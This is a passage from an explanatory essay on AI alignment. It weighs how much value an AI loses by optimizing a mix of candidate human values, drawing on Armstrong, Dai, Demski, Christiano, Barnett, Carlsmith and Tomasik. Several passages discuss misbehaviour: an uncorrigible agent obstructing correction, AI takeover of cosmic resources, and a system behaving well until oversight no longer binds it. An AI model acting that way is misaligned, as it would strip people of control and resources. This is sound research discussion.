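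Dai was not convinced that a mixed objective would prevent disaster, since optimizing the wrong mix might be an existential catastrophe. People could avoid this by shutting the agent down before it had used much of the universe, but that requires the agent to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Dai thought the AI's safety would then depend mostly on corrigibility. Without corrigibility, the agent would have a reason to obstruct people who were trying to work out what they value, because if they succeeded, their values would no longer match its own and they would want to change it.

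Armstrong had already said that he was not designing a corrigible agent. He compared his proposal to a low-impact agent, which avoids changing the world too much. He wanted an AI that doesn't maximize a narrow objective, gives some weight to a decent one, and doesn't behave too badly. He now added that researchers could pursue several approaches at once and use whichever looked best. If some fuzziness remained at the end, they could accept a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximizing a single candidate. He thought this was especially reasonable if human values have diminishing returns to resources, as he believes, but possibly acceptable even if they don't.

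Dai's point about corrigibility is hard to answer. If people can correct the agent early, they lose little from a bad mix, but they would also lose little from any other objective that does no irreversible harm before the correction. If they can't correct it, they bear the full loss from the mix forever, and the size of that loss depends on how the agent divides its resources.

### How a weighted sum divides resources

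Suppose there are n candidate values, each with its own use for resources, and that resources spent on one do nothing for the others. All have the same curve u. The agent divides a total of R into r₁, …, rₙ to maximize

w₁u(r₁) + … + wₙu(rₙ)

where the weights add up to 1. If candidate i is the right one, the ideal loss is u(R) − u(rᵢ).

The agent keeps moving resources to wherever one more unit adds most to the weighted total. With diminishing returns, it stops when wᵢu′(rᵢ) is the same for every candidate that receives anything, where u′ is the slope of the value curve. The four value curves used earlier lead to very different divisions of resources.

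With linear value, the slope is always 1, so the candidate with the highest weight gets everything. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that earns a point for each turn it spends on the correct one of two squares but never learns which one is correct. If it assigns a 50.1% probability to the left square being correct, it goes left and stays there forever.

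With the square-root curve, the slope is 1/(2√r), so √rᵢ is proportional to wᵢ. Candidate i then keeps this share of its maximum value:

wᵢ / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

When two values have weights of 5% and 95%, the one with the lower weight reaches 0.05/√(0.05² + 0.95²), or about 5%, of its maximum and gets only 0.3% of the resources. With equal weights, each value reaches 71% of its maximum.

With the logarithmic curve, wᵢ/rᵢ is the same for every candidate, so each one's share of the resources equals its weight. The loss is ln(1/wᵢ), which again does not depend on R. For a value with a weight of 5%, the loss is 3.0 units.

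With the satiable curve, the agent gives more resources to the heavier of two values than to the lighter one, and the difference is k × ln(w₁/w₂). With weights of 95% and 5%, the difference is 2.94k. If R is below that, the lighter value gets nothing. The agent divides any resources beyond 2.94k equally between the two values, so the loss shrinks towards zero as R grows.

The table shows the share of its maximum that each value keeps, first for two values weighted 5% and 95%, then for three values with the weights from the population-ethics example. The logarithmic row shows units lost instead of shares.

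| Curve | Weight 5% (against 95%) | Weight 45% | Weight 40% | Weight 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Square root | 5% | 73% | 64% | 24% |
| Logarithm (units lost) | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.90 |
| Satiable, R = 2k | 0% | 76% | 71% | 0% |
| Satiable, R = 10k | 97% | 98% | 97% | 93% |

Real views in population ethics could not be satisfied as easily in separate parts of the universe. The average view concerns average happiness across the whole population, so an agent that filled part of the universe with moderately happy people would lower the average even if it reserved another part for a few extremely happy people.

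Armstrong's defence based on diminishing returns therefore works well for satiable values with plentiful resources. It works much less well with square-root value, since a value with a small weight keeps only a small share, and barely works at all if returns are almost linear. Armstrong shows that if the robot's reward for the nth turn on a square falls as 1/(1 + ln n), the robot visits both squares infinitely often at any weights above zero. But with weights of 95% and 5%, and ignoring the turns lost by moving, it would spend about 66 million turns on the heavier square before first visiting the lighter one. The share of its time on the lighter square would then shrink towards zero.

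Suppose each weight is the probability that its candidate is right. With square-root value, an agent that optimizes the three-way mix gets an expected 62% of the attainable value, compared with 45% for an agent that pursues only the most likely candidate. For satiable value with R = 10k, the figures are 97% and 45%. With linear value, both agents pursue only the most likely candidate. Dividing resources among the candidates would reduce the risk of getting nothing, but it would not raise the expected value.

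Armstrong concludes that in the linear case, an agent that cares only about the right square would want the robot to go to whichever square the robot considers likelier, if the agent did not yet know which one that was. A robot that alternates between the squares wastes turns moving between them. An agent that cares only about the left square would agree, and the one that loses would object only after learning the probabilities. Armstrong suggests that people fear such outcomes partly because they know their values are not linear. A world with twice as much friendship but no fun is worse than a world with both.

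### Why a weight is not a share

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski asks why mixing several slightly wrong objectives should produce anything better than another slightly wrong objective. A candidate's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against the others but doesn't reserve any resources for it, so the agent may accept a terrible result for one candidate in return for moderate gains on many others.

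Demski's first estimate was that true utility needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. To see why, suppose each candidate's score runs from 0 to 1 and true utility has weight w. An outcome that fully satisfies true utility scores at least w. An outcome where true utility is only u scores at most wu + (1 − w). The agent can prefer the second outcome only if this is at least w, which means that

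u ≥ 2 − 1/w

A weight of 90% therefore guarantees at least 89% of the maximum true utility, and a weight of 60% guarantees at least 33%. There is no guarantee at 50% or below. None of the three views in the population-ethics example has a weight above 50%.

Armstrong replied that this worst case arises only if true utility is roughly linear in resources. For separate uses, the square-root and logarithmic curves support his claim, because they are so steep near zero that the agent always gives a neglected value some resources. The satiable curve is not steep enough to ensure this, as its row for R = 2k shows. Armstrong later explained that "resources" was shorthand for an assumption about how the features people care about combine. He expects true utility to resemble a smooth minimum of some of these features, so a smooth minimum of all of them would approximate it well.

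Demski preferred not to rely on assumptions about resources. He thought a better reason for hope was that the candidate values would all come from the same evidence about people. They should therefore agree about a great deal, which makes it hard to fail one completely while satisfying the rest. But he doubted that this was enough, because the candidates agree most about familiar situations, and an agent seeking very high scores has reason to leave those situations. The *AISC team report*, a 2023 follow-up on agents that deliberately limit their optimization, similarly argues that the best-looking actions usually lie far from the designers' data, where the agent depends on its prior assumptions about how reliable each measure is.

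In the discussion of Demski's post, a commenter suggested that a sensible agent would ask people about any plan that was very bad according to even one plausible candidate value. Demski answered that the agent would not use unlimited resources to gather information, such as a whole galaxy's resources to learn ever finer details of human preferences. At some point it would stop asking and optimize the remaining mix of candidate values.

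He also described an agent that gives equal weight to paperclips and staples. It has no reason to make half of the universe into each, but it might make objects that serve as both. If a combined object takes c times the material of a simple one, filling the universe with combined objects achieves 1/c of the maximum for each value, while making only paperclips achieves the maximum for paperclips and nothing for staples. The agent therefore chooses combined objects only if c is below 2.

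When values overlap in this way, even a linear mix can produce a good result for both. In one of Armstrong's variations, an extra square gives the left-hand value 0.7 points a turn and the right-hand value 0.5. With weights of 50.1% and 49.9%, the total is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the left square, so the robot goes to the shared square. In another variation, the shared square gives the left-hand value 1.5 and the right-hand value −0.1. The robot still goes there, and the right-hand value scores lower than if the robot had done nothing. Armstrong expects this kind of harm when values directly oppose each other, as when one is to have many flourishing lives and the other is only to prevent suffering.

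### Smooth minimums, products and scales

Designers who want to protect every candidate can replace the weighted sum with another rule. Let xᵢ be the share of its maximum that candidate i reaches. One version of the smooth minimum is

−(1/β) × ln(w₁e^(−βx₁) + … + wₙe^(−βxₙ))

This behaves like the weighted sum when β is close to zero and like the strict minimum when β is very large. Demski mentions another option, a weighted product, x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ. It equals zero if any candidate scores zero, so an agent never gains by abandoning one completely. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* discusses the same way of averaging as an alternative to expected utility. The product requires that no utility be negative, so it cannot handle futures worse than extinction unless designers move the zero point.

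The table applies these rules to two linear values with separate uses and weights of 5% and 95%. The last column again treats the weights as probabilities.

| Rule | Lighter value keeps | Heavier value keeps | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Weighted product | 5% | 95% | 91% |
| Smooth minimum, β = 10 | 35% | 65% | 63% |
| Strict minimum | 50% | 50% | 50% |

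The two shares always add up to 100%, because the values are linear and resources used for one do not serve the other. With a hundred such candidates, the strict minimum would give each of them 1%, and people would lose 99% of the attainable value whichever candidate was right. The strict minimum therefore prevents a total loss but still allows the astronomical waste that Dai feared.

The weighted product gives each linear value a share of resources equal to its weight. Some philanthropists divide their donations this way. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call the rule Proportionality and imagine a donor, Jane, torn between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. Many people think she should split her money in proportion to her confidence in each moral view.

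Kaczmarek and colleagues also show that literally splitting resources between views can fail. In one case, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another as the water rises. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it, and blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, but partly blocking both kills them all. Someone torn between counting all animals equally and giving giraffes more weight should not split the effort. In another case, Jane is torn between a view that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If she funds fertility treatment and contraception equally, the effects cancel out, though both views would have supported bed nets against malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose resolving such conflicts as if the views were people bargaining with each other. An agent that maximizes an equally weighted sum of the views' scores,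 each scaled from 0 to 1, also avoids both mistakes, because it evaluates the combined result instead of giving each view its own budget.

The choice of rule affects the loss even when the agent considers every possible value. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an earlier post by Armstrong, people care about five known variables and 100 others hidden among 1,000. The agent has 1,000 units to invest, and each variable grows roughly as the square root of the investment in it. An agent that considers only the five known variables invests 200 units in each, which raises each to about 14 and leaves nothing for the others.

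Armstrong then makes up to 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", so that they need 40 times the investment to reach the same level. With 99 stiff variables, an agent that maximizes the expected average of everything people care about raises the known variables to about 8.4, ordinary unknown ones to 0.84 and stiff ones to 0.02. If it maximizes the expected minimum instead, it raises all of them to about 0.45, because people almost certainly care about at least one stiff variable.

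The agent that maximized the average loses about 95% of the attainable utility if true utility is the minimum, while the agent that maximized the minimum loses about 60% if true utility is the average. Armstrong prefers the more cautious approach of maximizing the minimum because he thinks human value is fragile. His model gives the agent a complete list of things people might care about, but he acknowledges that a real agent would have to find them and might not know whether people want more or less of each.

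The result also depends on the scale of each utility function. If someone rewrites the average view in units that make its scores four times as large, its effective weight rises from 15 to 60, while the other two stay at 45 and 40. With linear value, the agent then gives it everything. A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* pointed out that changing scales is equivalent to changing weights. Armstrong recommends normalizing the functions first, for example so that each runs from 0 to 1, because otherwise the agent will favour values that happen to be easy to satisfy. He admits that every standard method introduces some distortion. The weighted product avoids part of the problem, because multiplying one score by a constant doesn't affect which outcome has the highest product.

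Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparing value between moral theories can recommend a series of choices that every theory under consideration ranks below the opposite choices in expected value. His criticism covers normalization by variance, which sets each theory's scale by how widely its scores vary.

### Mixing pleasure and preferences

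In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI maximizes qUₚ + (1 − q)Uₕ, where Uₚ measures how far people's preferences are satisfied and Uₕ measures their pleasure. At q = 5%, people are generally happy, and the AI follows any preferences that don't make them unhappy. At q = 95%, it follows any preferences that don't make them extremely miserable. These futures could differ enormously over the whole universe, but Armstrong considers both acceptable and far better than the result of maximizing a random utility function. He thinks few people would risk the universe's survival to adjust q within that range.

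He sees real danger beyond it. As q approaches 0, people are happy but have no influence over what happens, and as q approaches 1, they might get everything they choose and still be miserable.

Dai asked why 5% should be far enough from zero. If moving from q = 100% to q = 5% halves Uₚ, and Uₚ turns out to be the correct utility function, the loss is as bad as a 50% existential risk. This follows from the rule that equates a guaranteed loss of some fraction of value with an equal chance of losing everything. Dai doubted that anyone should call that outcome adequate.

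If pleasure and preferences had separate uses for resources, the loss could be even larger than in Dai's example. With the square-root curve, giving Uₚ a weight of 5% means losing 95% of it, and keeping half would require a weight of about 37%. With a satiable curve and R = 10k, the loss at a weight of 5% is only 3%. In reality, the uses overlap because people often prefer pleasant things. If a pill could keep people happy without interfering with anything else they wanted, the AI could maximize both values, and q would hardly matter.

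Armstrong conceded that his threshold was vague, and suggested that a smooth minimum might work better than a minimum percentage. He also pointed out that losing something they value seems to bother people more than an equal gain pleases them, which he took as a reason to give every preference some influence on the future. But he rejected Dai's supposition that Uₚ might turn out to be correct, because he thought people have some of both values and no particular q is the true one.

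### Whether people have real values to lose

If Armstrong is right, there may be no "real values" by which to judge the waste that Dai described. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He thinks the first three problems are relatively easy to deal with, but the last is not. For example, when an elected leader starts to act like an authoritarian, the situation is partly like a tyranny, which people should resist, and partly like an ordinary political dispute, which they should settle by voting. People who have never faced this situation may not yet have a preference about it.

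More observation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong co-wrote a paper proving that an observer cannot work out an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assumptions about how rational it is. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding.

Charlie Steiner takes a similar position in *Goodhart: Endgame*. He argues that even complete knowledge of a person's brain would leave several acceptable ways to describe what that person wants, so we can compare an inferred set of values only with other inferred sets. He thinks the idea of human preference no longer applies in the strange futures where these descriptions disagree most. He does not expect to find a hidden ideal there, and he thinks an AI should avoid such futures. A commenter objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI systems to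 invent new technologies.

Without a single utility function, the formulas for ideal and actual loss do not give a single answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that under some moral views, certain prospects cannot be compared at all and outcomes have no numerical values. Demski wrote that if people have no true utility function, it is unclear how to even ask how well an agent has done.

But Dai's objection still applies if there is no single true function, because the loss is defined for each candidate. With the square-root curve, the mix of three views loses 27% by the total view's standard, 36% by the compromise's and 76% by the average view's. If our values are indeterminate, we can't say which figure is the loss, but none of them is close to zero. A universe full of paperclips would be a total loss by all three standards.

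Loss can also be measured against the mix itself. If a person's values really are 45% one thing, 15% another and 40% a third, an agent that optimizes this mix loses nothing, and rounding it to the total view would be the mistake. With the square-root curve, mixing loses 27% if the total view is right, and rounding loses the same 27% if the mix is right. With the satiable curve and R = 10k, mixing loses 2% and rounding loses 54%. Someone who thinks values are satiable and doubts that people have a single set of real values therefore has a strong reason to prefer the mix.

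People might also settle on one candidate later, and Dai feared they would do so after the agent had already used the resources. Whether their eventual view should count as their real values is disputed. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong argues against reflective equilibrium, the state in which people have revised their preferences until they are all consistent. Very simple preferences reach this state easily, so he thinks that aiming for it risks discarding things people care about. A person who settled on the average view after long reflection would probably disagree, and on the linear curve would find that the agent had devoted no resources to that view.

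## What resources spent on other values are worth

Dai's charge of astronomical waste assumes that people gain nothing from resources spent on values they do not hold. But such spending might benefit them a little, or do them so much harm that they would rather the resources had gone unused. Let x be the share of resources that goes to what people want. Let v be what a unit spent on the agent's other goals is worth to people, as a fraction of what it would be worth in its best use. If value is linear, people get x + (1 − x)v of the attainable value, so the share they lose is

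(1 − x)(1 − v)

The loss is total if the agent leaves people no resources and its projects are worthless to them (v = 0). It falls to 75% if those projects are worth a quarter as much to people as the best use of the same resources (v = 0.25), and to 99% if the projects are worthless but people keep a hundredth of the resources. If the agent leaves people nothing and creates things as bad as the best things are good (v = −1), people lose twice what they could have gained.

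### Value in the agent's own projects

In 2018 Christiano asked when an AI system with other values would be a good successor to humanity. He counted it as one if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, one that tries to do what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned future is worth 1, a future under a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. He guessed that the value of an unaligned AI's own flourishing would, on average, make up for 25% of what people lose by building it. He added that more thought could change this estimate to zero or to more than 90%.

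Christiano rejected the view that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. He argued, in a passage quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, that people who hold this view compare AI systems to children when they could just as well compare them to corporations. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through the universe maximizing some strange version of profit.

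His example of a possible good successor was a civilization that evolved inside a computer simulation of Earth. Its makers would hand it the real world only if they expected it to do the same in their place, a version of the golden rule. A commenter replied that this civilization would be a good successor because its values were already close to ours. If the commenter is right, the example shows that there is more than one way to get values roughly right, but it doesn't show that resources spent on wrong values can be worth much.

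Barnett is more optimistic. He takes the standpoint of a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, and argues from these premises:

- An AI's well-being or satisfied preferences count as much as a human's.
- Unaligned AI systems would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. Most theories also explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that machines could share.
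- Developers train AI systems largely on human data, so even systems with the wrong values would probably share many human ideas about what is worthwhile.
- Few humans are total utilitarians. They create other conscious beings mostly in order to use them, as with farm animals, and many would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with happy minds.

Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of aligning AI with human preferences is very uncertain and plausibly about zero. He still thinks alignment is clearly good for the people alive when it happens. He compares two likely futures, one under human control and one under AI control, whereas ideal loss compares a future with the best attainable one. Both of his futures could fall 99% short of the best. The choice between them would then matter little, but the loss would be enormous.

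In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a commenter named Ryan objected that nearly all moral value will come from agents who are trying to create it. He expects a computer that runs good experiences for their own sake to produce far more value than the same computer doing economically useful work. Even if two agents both try to create good experiences, he guessed that one agent's choices could easily be a hundred times less valuable by the other's standards. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a similar point about goods that agents with many different goals would produce as a means, such as knowledge and feats of engineering. For example, someone who wants to own as many books as possible will end up with far more books than someone who only wants to be well-read.

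Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much well-being as one that makes somebody else happy. Ryan still disagreed. He argued that there would be far fewer beings if selfish agents didn't want to create more of them, and that ten billion humans enjoying themselves would be a negligible population by cosmic standards. He also thought current training methods were more likely to give AI systems preferences about outcomes than about their own experiences.

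Ryan's figure of a hundredfold difference puts v at 0.01. An AI that fills the universe with its own idea of good experiences would then lose 99% of the attainable value if value is linear in resources, but almost nothing if value is satiable and resources are plentiful. Barnett's premises suggest that v is probably above zero, but not that it is near Christiano's 0.9, unless the AI's goals come close to maximizing well-being.

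The two also disagree about what humans would do with the universe. Ryan pointed out that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they call altruism. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. It estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. People much richer than today's billionaires might give more once they had satisfied their personal wants. But some selfish wants have no natural limit, since a person could collect galaxies or try to own more monuments than a rival.

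Another commenter, Rohin, used a simple model to argue for human control. Suppose a million sets of values are compatible with humanity's moral concepts, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI gives equal weight to each of the thousand, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI has S sets drawn at random from the million. The chance that yours is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets 1/S, so its expected weight is 1/1,000,000 whatever S is.

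If weights translate into shares of resources and value is linear, human control is a thousand times better for you than an unaligned AI. If value is satiable and resources are plentiful, the comparison depends on S, the number of sets of values the AI has. A thousandth of the universe is more than enough for you, so human control gives you nearly everything you want. An unaligned AI has only a 0.1% chance of doing so if it has a thousand sets of values, but a 50% chance if it has 500,000.

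Barnett asked whether the same reasoning would also count against the next generation of humans, whose values are also unknown. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so it may be fragile even among humans. Rohin expected to share more values with future humans than with AI systems, because future humans share more of his background. He conceded that his model did not capture his views on how easily utilitarianism might have failed to develop. But he thought that some humans are utilitarians partly because of pleasure, pain and empathy, which AI systems might not have.

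### A small share for people

An agent could also leave people some resources of their own. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* describes a dispute about whether AIs would do this. Christiano thinks AI systems will plausibly be at least somewhat nice, as humans are to animals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky founded, disagree.

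The optimistic argument is that an agent able to settle the galaxies would spare humanity if it cared about people even very slightly, because doing so would use a minute fraction of its resources. Its second premise is that training on human data would probably give the agent that slight care. According to one reply to the same question, language models trained on such data reproduce about as wide a range of kindness as people show on the internet.

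In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares disputes the second premise, arguing that the wish for unfamiliar minds to flourish is a product of human history, so an AI system need not share it. In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky accepts that sparing people would take few resources but denies that this is a reason to do it. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77, yet a billionaire does not give $77 to every stranger who asks. The agent would forgo even that much light only if it had some positive concern for people.

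People could not expect to buy their share either. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to be so much more powerful than humans that humans would have almost nothing to offer them in trade. The theory of comparative advantage shows that a strong party can gain from trading with a weak one, but the strong party may gain more by taking the weak party's land and sunlight. The agent might also treat people as a threat, because people who had built one powerful AI could build a rival.

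If several AI systems are competing for resources, slight care for humans also has to survive the competition. Another reply to the question mentions two ways it might. Very patient systems could secure their resources first and act on their particular values much later, though this would help people only if they survived until then. Or a single system could get so far ahead that it had no competitors to worry about.

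The table shows how much of the attainable value different shares of the resources would preserve if the rest were worth nothing to people. It assumes 10^22 stars in 20 billion galaxies.

| Left to people | Linear | Satiable, k = one star | Satiable, k = the sunlight Earth receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sunlight Earth receives | 5 × 10^-32 | 5 × 10^-10 | 63% |
| One star | 10^-22 | 63% | over 99.9% |
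| One galaxy | 5 × 10^-11 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of everything | 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Whether an agent would be slightly nice therefore matters greatly to someone whose values are easily satisfied. With the lowest k in the table, raising the chance that people keep the Sun from 10% to 50% is worth 40% of everything attainable. For someone with linear values, the same change is worth 4 × 10^-23 of everything attainable. On either curve, people who kept the Earth much as it is now would have an actual loss of about zero.

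### Trade between values

People with different values may do much better by trading if each group has something the other wants. Forethought thinks a near-best future is most likely to come about through trade between people who discover and pursue what is truly valuable and people who don't. It does not expect most people in power to be in the first group.

Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants the greatest total well-being. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both get almost everything they want. The minority could trade its claims nearby for distant galaxies, or get them by letting the majority have its share sooner. If the minority began with 1% of all resources, trade would raise its share to nearly 100%, and the majority would lose almost nothing it values.

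A similar bargain could help beings whom most people neglect. If most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it cheaply, a minority that cared a lot could pay them to do so.

Trade works much less well between two groups that both value resources linearly and don't discount the future, because neither can give up resources at little loss. Both can still gain from what Forethought calls a hybrid good, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If each group holds half the resources, and the hybrid is worth 80% as much to each as its own favourite use, putting all the resources into the hybrid raises each group from 50% to 80% of the attainable value. If the hybrid is worth less than half as much to each, they do better by keeping their resources separate. Forethought expects people with linear views to want such particular things that good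 hybrids will be rare. Similar views may even be harder to reconcile than different ones. For example, two people who want to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

How much a linear view gets therefore depends mostly on how much power its supporters start with. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N has the right altruistic preferences, such people will make up about 10 in N of those with linear preferences of any kind. If N is 1,000 and power is equal, they could end up with around 1% of the universe after everyone else had traded their surplus away, which by their standards would still be a 99% loss.

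Threats could destroy much of what trade achieves. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Even if nobody carries out such a threat, the person threatened may lose most of their resources by giving in. If bad things count for 100 times as much as good ones, using 1% of resources to carry out threats cancels all the good the other 99% can do. The table shows how likely Forethought thinks trade is to produce a mostly-great future, meaning one worth over half as much as the best feasible future.

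| Type of view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, bad subtracted from good first, bad not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Low ceiling, bad subtracted from good first, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Low ceiling, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely, and possibly worse than extinction | Likely |
| No ceiling | Uncertain or unlikely | Unlikely, unless hybrids work well |

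In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, which still implies an expected loss of at least 90%. Even the higher estimate depends on many groups keeping some power. If a few people or a single AI system controlled everything, nobody else would have anything to trade, and a majority that held all the votes could ban what a minority valued most.

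### Other people's ideal futures

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the argument that value is fragile also applies between humans. According to that argument, extreme optimization of a slightly wrong objective produces something about as good as a random arrangement of matter. The argument sets no minimum size for the difference between objectives, so it implies that if two people's values still differ slightly after careful reflection, a universe optimized for one person's values would be nearly worthless to the other.

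Some people already hold the values in Yudkowsky's examples of disaster. Carlsmith has friends who would accept an endless repetition of the best experience, or a blissful life inside a simulation. If they still accepted these on reflection, Yudkowsky's argument would put them in the same position as an AI that wants only paperclips. In everyday life, classical utilitarians have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree slightly about the best kind of pleasure, and each fill the universe with something the other considered second-rate.

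Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that humans would agree after enough reflection because they share genes, brains and upbringing. Soares describes the first AI minds as messy collections of conflicting parts, with final goals that depend on how those minds happen to resolve the conflicts, and Carlsmith thinks this description fits humans too. Many human values are also selfish. Two egoists might agree entirely about what makes a life good and still want opposite things, because each wants the good life for himself.

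Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that one can trust only oneself at this moment, because even reading a book or falling in love could change one's values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks that many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and that there are many ways to question the argument's premises.

His argument doesn't refute the fragility claim, but anyone who makes that claim must either deny that a typical stranger's ideal future would be good, or accept that some differences in values are harmless and explain why an AI system's would not be. The explanation could be that humans share a few indispensable components of value that an AI might lack. This fits Yudkowsky's view that only some omissions are fatal, but it doesn't cover people who reject one of those components.

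If strangers' ideal futures would be nearly worthless to you, the fragility claim applies more widely, but a misaligned AI makes less difference. Suppose value is linear in resources, ten billion people divide the universe equally, and everyone else's projects are worth nothing to you. You get one ten-billionth of the attainable value, so you lose 99.99999999% under human control and 100% under the AI. If limited resources can satisfy your values, your share of two galaxies would be plenty, and only the AI would cause a serious loss.

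Forethought also doubts that humans would agree after reflection while AI systems and aliens reached different views. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures should produce them, and shared human preferences seem too vague to settle this. For people to agree that precisely, something about the world would have to lead them to the same answer, such as better arguments for one moral view or a quality in good experiences that anyone who has them can recognize. It might lead AI systems there too, so a misaligned AI that reflected in the same way might produce a future that people would endorse.

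Carlsmith suggests considering the balance of power rather than asking whose values are safe to optimize without limit. Humans have always had different values, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and other people's strength prevent anyone from taking everything. A commenter on his essay added that ordinary population growth fills the world with people who don't share our values and reduces our relative power, but doesn't seem to make us worse off. Carlsmith points out that a variety of powerful agents is not enough, because a world divided between agents that make staples and agents that make thumbtacks might contain nothing we value. People who care about good things also need enough power to protect those things.

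### Objectives that create what people abhor

An agent that maximizes only paperclips has little reason to create minds, except as workers, but an agent whose objective is almost right would create minds, bodies and relationships in enormous numbers. One remaining error in that objective could make those lives terrible. For example, an agent that maximized the number of conscious beings, regardless of how they felt, could fill space with miserable ones. Then v would be negative, and people would lose more than everything they could have gained.

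*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu et al., 2019) describes a small accident of this kind at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to continue passages of text in ways that human raters liked. The objective was the raters' predicted score minus a penalty for straying from natural language. A coding error reversed the sign of the score, so the model was trained to get the lowest ratings. The same error reversed the penalty's sign twice, so the penalty still worked. The model therefore kept writing fluent text, whereas reversing the whole objective would probably have produced gibberish. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

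The output was as bad as possible, worse than useless gibberish, because the rest of the system worked. It accurately measured what people disliked and could write it well.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, applied this reasoning to powerful AI in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* (2018). An AI with values far from human ones would probably create few minds, and a perfectly aligned AI would treat minds well. An AI whose values were slightly wrong could create vast numbers of minds and treat them appallingly. Expected suffering might therefore be highest when alignment is nearly perfect, so work that brings AI systems closer to human values could make the future worse.

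Whether a research programme does more harm than good depends on how often near misses happen and how bad they are. Suppose a programme raises the chance of a perfect outcome from 10% to 50%, but also raises the chance of a terrible near miss from 0.1% to 1%. If every other outcome is worth 0, the programme does more harm than good when a near miss is more than about 44 times as bad as the perfect outcome is good. Someone who thinks the worst suffering outweighs the greatest happiness by that much would have reason to oppose the programme, while someone who weighs them equally would support it.

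Critics can reply that such outcomes are very unlikely. Few errors exactly reverse what people want, and most would lead to something neither good nor bad. A learned objective may not have a single sign that an error could flip. If it did, and the sign flipped, the system would behave so badly that developers would normally notice long before it gained power. Ziegler and colleagues' accident shows that a reversal can go unnoticed overnight, but not that it could go unnoticed through months of testing. Tomasik's argument is harder to dismiss if the reversal occurs after testing, or if the system behaves well until it no longer needs to.

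An efficient agent may also have no use for suffering. If its only goal were to keep as many humans alive as possible, it might use the fewest resources by keeping them unconscious. But in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may have evolved because it is a simple way to guide behaviour. An agent indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain if they worked better that way. This risk exists even when an AI's goals are nothing like ours, so a paperclip-maximizer could also be worse than an empty universe, and the difference between near misses and other failures would be smaller than Tomasik supposes.

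Designers could also make reversals less harmful. Yudkowsky has argued for keeping a complete description of human values out of early AI systems, so that no single error could turn one against everything people care about. He also considered adding a meaningless event to the objective and ranking it as the worst possible outcome, so that a reversed agent would spend its resources causing it. He did not think designers could rely on such a simple patch. The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed a related defence against threats, called a surrogate goal. The agent also cares about preventing something harmless, so anyone who wants to threaten it has a reason to threaten that instead of what people value.

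## Limits on optimization that cap the loss

Designers can limit how far an agent with a flawed objective may depart from behaviour known to be tolerable, rather than changing what the agent wants with a surrogate goal. Such a limit can cap the loss even if nobody knows what is wrong with the objective.

### Quantilizers

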